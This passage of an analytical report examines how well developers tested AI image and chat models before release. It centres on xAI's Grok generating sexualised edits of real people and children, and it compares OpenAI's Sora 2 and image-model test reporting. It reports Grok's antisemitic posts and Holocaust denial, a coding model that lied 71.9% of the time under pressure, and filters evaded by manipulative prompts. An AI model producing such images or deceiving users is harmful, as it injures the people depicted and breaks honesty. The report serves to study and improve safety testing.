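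Companies sometimes treat private people as well as studios, or better. Sora 2's opt-in rule, at least as written, gave an ordinary living person more protection at launch than Disney had. X took 16 days to restrict Grok's edits of real people, as long as King's estate waited. The larger difference is what a complaint can achieve. The studios and the estate got OpenAI to change what Sora would make, whereas a woman who reports a picture to X can at best get that picture removed. In the researchers' trials, even identical copies of a reported picture stayed online until someone reported each one.

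## What these cases show about testing before release

Illegal output does not by itself prove that a developer tested its model badly. The developer may never have tested for the problem, may have found it and released the product anyway, may have missed it because it was rare, or may have introduced it after testing. Grok's sexualised pictures were far too common to have been missed for that reason, and former employees say that staff had warned managers about the danger. xAI has published test results for Grok's text, but apparently none on whether Grok makes sexual pictures of real people. The law makes it hard to test for CSAM, but that does not explain the failures with pictures of adults.

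### Four explanations for a failure

A developer's records would usually show which explanation is right. Outsiders have to work it out from how often the output appears, when it began and what former employees say.

| Explanation | What the developer's records would show | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested for it | No tests of that kind of request before release | Whether simple requests produce the output |
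| The company found it and accepted it | Test results, warnings or a decision from before release | Employees' accounts and the company's own statements |
| It was too rare to find | Many relevant tests with few or no failures | How often it happens in live use |
| The company introduced it after testing | Good results, then a change to the model, its instructions or the product around it | Whether the output began soon after a change |

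Only the first is a clear case of inadequate testing. If the company found the problem and accepted it, the tests worked and the decision to release was the mistake. If the problem was rare, whether testing was inadequate depends largely on how many tests the company could reasonably have run. If a later change caused the problem, the company should have repeated its tests.

xAI has openly released a model that failed one of its own tests. In August 2025 it set a limit for a test that pressures models to lie: a model should lie less than half the time. A week later it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9% of the time, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. xAI argued that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. That is a fair point about a coding tool, and nothing illegal seems to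 have come of it. But a regulator who asked only whether xAI had tested the model would have missed the problem.

### How many tests it takes

If a share *p* of requests produces abusive output, a tester who tries *n* random requests has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of seeing at least one failure. Fontana and colleagues found intimate fakes in about 3% of the public conversations in which Grok made an image. At that rate, one employee could try 100 random requests in a day and find the problem with probability 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

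| Share of requests that fail | Random tests | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 46% |
| 3% | 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 95% |

Rare failures are harder to find by testing. If one request in a million fails, 3,000 tests will almost certainly find nothing, but a service with 10 million requests a day will produce about ten cases daily. A developer could test conscientiously and still get its first complaint on launch day. Some services are larger. In February 2026, xAI announced that its Grok Imagine generator had made 1.245 billion videos in 30 days (Social Media Today, 2026), or about 41.5 million a day.

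After *n* random tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. (If the rate were exactly 3/*n*, all *n* tests would still pass about 5% of the time.) After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 failures a day on a service with 10 million daily requests.

The developer would need 3 million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. Grok Imagine makes that many videos in less than two hours, so computing power is probably not the main difficulty. A person or program also has to judge every result, and a program that misses one bad video in ten would make the product look safer than it is.

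These calculations give only a rough idea of what xAI could have known in December 2025. The 3% comes from live public use after X had restricted the feature, and xAI had no live requests to sample before launch. It excludes requests that Grok refused, because Fontana and colleagues studied only conversations with an image. It also includes intimate fakes, some of which may have been lawful.

The cases were not independent, since nine users accounted for a fifth of them. Counting users instead of cases avoids that problem. The confirmed cases involved 4.2% of the people who had asked for images, so a trial with 100 ordinary users would have had about a 99% chance of including at least one such person. But volunteers who knew the company was watching would probably have behaved better.

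Skilled red-teamers also find problems much faster than random testing would, because they start with the requests most likely to expose them. When Reuters reporters tested Grok's chatbot in January, 45 of their first 55 prompts produced sexualised pictures. At that rate, the chance that three such prompts would produce none is below 1%.

A skilled tester's results don't show how often ordinary users will run into a failure. The 3/*n* rule works only if the tests resemble the requests the product will receive.

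### What xAI disclosed about its tests

A model card, or system card, is a document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one and published the card in August. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the company had committed to be open about its risk assessments and their outcomes, according to Fortune (2025). xAI may have tested the model before release, but without a card, nobody outside the company could check those tests.

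xAI also publishes a framework that sets out which risks it manages. In the August 2025 version, xAI (2025) covered two: malicious use, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct or stop a model. The next version, xAI (2025), carries the date 30 December 2025, the day after X launched picture editing. Its part on malicious use is about weapons of mass destruction, large-scale violence and cyberattacks. It does not mention sexual images.

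The December framework's omission of deepfakes is limited evidence that xAI didn't test for them. xAI wrote the framework to comply with a California law on catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company can comply with that law without mentioning deepfakes, and xAI could have tested for them under another policy.

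xAI also presented Grok's public replies on X as a way of evaluating the model in the real world, and said that it monitored them, "observing and rapidly responding to the presentation of risks". It was referring to the kinds of risk covered by the framework, so it had not promised to look for pictures of undressed women. But anyone monitoring those replies in the first week of January would have seen thousands of sexualised pictures an hour, and X did not limit the feature until 9 January.

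In the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) named four main areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Sexual images were still not among them, although the company said it might assess other risks. It also added a useful provision that it may retest a model if a new integration into its systems materially increases the risk. Adding an editing button under every photograph on X would have been an obvious reason to retest.

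xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, six weeks before the editing feature came out. xAI wrote that it used filters to reject requests for CSAM, among other subjects, but it gave results only for biology and chemistry, not for CSAM. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when testers added text meant to manipulate it. xAI reported no tests of the pictures Grok makes.

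The card also describes a refusal test with several thousand harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI admitted that the results in earlier cards had mistakenly covered only the English prompts. The test did not include Polish or Turkish, the languages in which Grok had insulted politicians that July, or French, the language in which it posted its Holocaust denial on the date of the card.

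Each prompt in that test was a single request, but people who abused the image editor often did something more complicated. In three quarters of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, users asked for at least two kinds of change to the picture, and some requests looked harmless without the attached image. A model could do well on blunt single requests and still fail on requests like these.

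Three months after the scandal, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) listed misuse tests for chat, agent tasks, and hidden instructions in material the model reads, but no test for pictures. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model complied with 0.00% of requests in a child safety test. Grok 4.6 produces only text, so this result doesn't show whether an image generator would make a sexual picture of a child. xAI also didn't report how many requests it tried. If it tried 1,000, and they were a fair sample of real requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

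xAI may have tested its image tools privately. It said in November 2026 that classifiers check every prompt and every output, and a company that runs such classifiers presumably has some idea how often they fail. The error rates would be more informative than anything in the cards.

### Safety staff and internal warnings

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the most detailed account of safety work inside the two companies. It draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees. It reports that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a figure Vergnolle repeats. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

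The team's purpose matters as well as its size, because it was there to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A team ten times the size might have spent its time on those and never tested the image editor. Other safety work rested with a small group of senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, weeks before X launched picture editing.

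According to two people, X's own safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's main defence against CSAM was hash matching, which can't catch new pictures.

One person who worked on Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" someone were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If that is roughly right, a tester would have needed only two or three attempts to find the problem. The estimate comes from a single anonymous source and describes an earlier version of the tool. Musk, xAI and X did not answer the newspaper's detailed questions.

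Siddiqui and colleagues also report that xAI had told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that had changed, and the person working on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This supports Vergnolle's view that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. A company can have good reasons to train on adult content, since people may lawfully want it. But that training also gives the model what it needs to undress real people in images, so the company then needs much better protection for them.

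### What OpenAI measures

Before it released Sora 2, OpenAI looked for the right risk, the non-consensual use of a person's likeness. In its *Sora 2 System Card*, published with its safety test results, the company named this as a new danger and said that internal red-teamers had helped it prepare. It began with limited invitations, barred video uploads, and restricted uploads of pictures showing a realistic person. The upload limits closed off the easiest way to abuse a stranger's photograph.

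Sora 2 generated Bryan Cranston's face and voice without his consent, which shows that a company can identify a risk, test for it and take sensible precautions, yet miss a case involving a famous actor. The testing may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many other people the restrictions protected.

OpenAI's 2026 cards for its image generators are more useful models for a test of sexual deepfakes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes one check on the text and images a user supplies and another on the finished picture. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the company sorts the results of its adversarial tests into three groups:

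| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safe generated | The prompt asked for something harmful, but the picture was safe |
| Unsafe generation blocked | The safeguards stopped the request or the picture, so the user saw nothing |
| Unsafe generation presented | The picture was harmful and nothing stopped it |

The division shows how much a product depends on its filters. Two products might each let through 10 harmful pictures in 1,000 adversarial tests. In the first, the model makes 20 harmful pictures and the filter stops half. In the second, the model makes 500 and the filter stops 490. Users would see the same number from each product, but they would see far more from the second model if its filter broke or another company used the model without it.

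OpenAI cautions that these figures do not show how often harmful prompts occur in real use, because it chose the test prompts to cause failures. The figures also depend on what OpenAI counts as harmful. If a developer's rules allow pictures of strangers in bikinis, it will count those pictures as safe in its tests, even if the women in them object.

### Testing for CSAM without committing a crime

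A successful test for CSAM may itself be a crime, and legislators in Britain and the EU have started to deal with this.

| Place | How the law treats testing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A minister can permit selected organisations to possess CSAM generators for testing | A developer without permission remains at risk |
| EU | The new ban allows red-teaming to check compliance, where national law has a "without right" defence | National criminal laws may differ |
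| United States | Federal law does not appear to have a general exception for developers' tests | A tester could face prosecution for making or possessing the result |

In recital 13 of the regulation that introduced the ban, the European Parliament and Council list red-teaming among the legitimate activities the ban should not prevent, provided that the purpose is to assess whether the system complies with the ban. But the recital ties this to defences in national law, so a developer with testers in several countries could be protected in one and at risk of prosecution in another.

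In the United States, the ruling for Steven Anderegg won't help companies much, because it covers only possession at home. A developer testing a model would be generating the pictures at work.

Developers can still test a good deal without making an illegal picture. They can send prohibited requests to the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected and count how many get through. They can also check whether the model undresses adults who have agreed to take part, and whether it can tell children from adults in ordinary photographs. If an editor readily undresses adults and often mistakes teenagers for adults, the company has enough evidence to conclude that it would probably undress teenagers too.

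These substitutes have limits. A filter may pass a request that the model would have refused anyway, or the model may behave differently when the subject is a child. Lawyers would also have to approve the details in each country. But the substitutes would have partly answered the question the defendants in Amsterdam left open when they said they had not tried prompts that specified a minor's age.

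The legal obstacle to testing also applies to only a small part of what went wrong with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that fewer than 1% of the sexualised images appeared to show children. xAI could have tested for the rest using photographs of consenting employees.

### Which explanation fits each case

| Case | Most likely explanation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's edits of adults on X | Found and accepted | Warnings from X's safety teams, and one worker's estimate that Grok usually complied |
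| Grok's sexual images of children | Not directly tested | What the defendants told the Amsterdam court |
| Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 | Introduced after testing | They began within days of new instructions |
| Grok's Holocaust denial in French | Unclear | xAI does not seem to have explained it |
| False accusations from ChatGPT and Gemma | Known in general, but each statement too rare to find | Developers already warned users about false output |
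| Famous characters in Sora 2 | Found and accepted | OpenAI told studios about the opt-out before launch |
| Bryan Cranston's likeness in Sora 2 | Unclear | OpenAI had tested for misuse of likenesses |
| Famous characters in Seedance 2.0 | Not tested, or found and accepted | A tester only had to type a character's name |

"Accepted" may be too strong for the first case. Managers can ignore a warning without deciding that the risk is worth taking, and the evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources. The states and victims suing the company may be able to obtain the messages. If those messages showed that X's warnings never reached anyone at xAI who could act on them, it would be more accurate to say that nobody with responsibility had tested the product.

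Rarity is a good explanation for why testing missed the false accusations, but not for the other failures. A developer can measure how often a chatbot invents crimes for a sample of names, but it can't check every name a user might type. But the general problem was well known, so Google could have predicted that Gemma would defame somebody, though probably not that it would defame Marsha Blackburn.

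Tests before release can't protect a product if one person can change its instructions afterwards. In February 2025, an employee changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone to confirm the change, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the instructions then in public use, which is good practice but helps only until someone edits those instructions.

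### The hindsight objection

Developers can reasonably reply that because no safeguard is perfect, a service that makes millions of pictures a day will produce some illegal ones whatever the company does. They can also point out that companies receive warnings about many harms that never happen, and that after a scandal people remember only the one that came true. Users also think of things no tester would, so developers can argue that finding and fixing problems after release is a normal part of making a product safe.

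Testing before release cannot catch everything. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families and is very critical of Grok, accepts that "most chatbots have some safety gaps". The new EU ban requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, not perfect ones. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* says that people can see and delete any video that uses their likeness, including drafts by other users, a tool they would not need if testing caught every problem.

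The objection about hindsight applies to some of the warnings. More than thirty organisations wrote to the White House about Grok months before the scandal, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, which argues that the failure was foreseeable. The organisations were worried about Grok's safety in general and its use by federal agencies, so a company could read such a letter without thinking of a photo-editing button.

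Other warnings described something that had already happened. In August 2025 RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, published *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. It quoted Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who had got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used Grok Imagine, without asking for nudity. Two months earlier, a post on X about Grok undressing women had drawn more than 27 million views. Acting on these warnings only required trying the same thing to see whether it still worked.

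Some evidence supports the defence based on quick correction. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the @grok images in its sample showed people in minimal attire in late December, but less than 10% did by 13 and 14 January. X's limit to subscribers reduced the number of pictures but not necessarily the share that were revealing, so xAI had probably improved its safeguards as well, and two weeks is a reasonable time for a difficult repair.

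The company's conduct in the first of those weeks is harder to defend. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that it threatened users but announced no change to Grok. The later repairs also left gaps on Grok's website and in its app. Musk said on 14 January that the company fixes such bugs immediately, but on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people who looked like minors.

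A company that plans to learn from its users can release a feature to a small group first. Before the surge, Grok's account was posting about 35,000 images a day, according to figures in The New York Times (2026). If X had offered picture editing to only enough users to produce 1% of that number, it would have had about 350 images to review on the first day. At the 3% rate that Fontana and colleagues later measured, about ten of them would have been intimate fakes. One person could have reviewed the images in a morning, seen the problem and switched the feature off.

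xAI might answer that nobody can look at every picture once millions of people are using a product. Fontana and colleagues' own method suggests that a program could do much of the work. If X had held back everything that their openly available AI model flagged, it would have stopped all the confirmed cases and wrongly blocked about 2% of the conversations. That is a real cost to users, but a modest one, and X could have reduced it by having people review the flagged pictures. The model may not have been available when X launched the feature in December. By March it was, and Grok was still posting the pictures.
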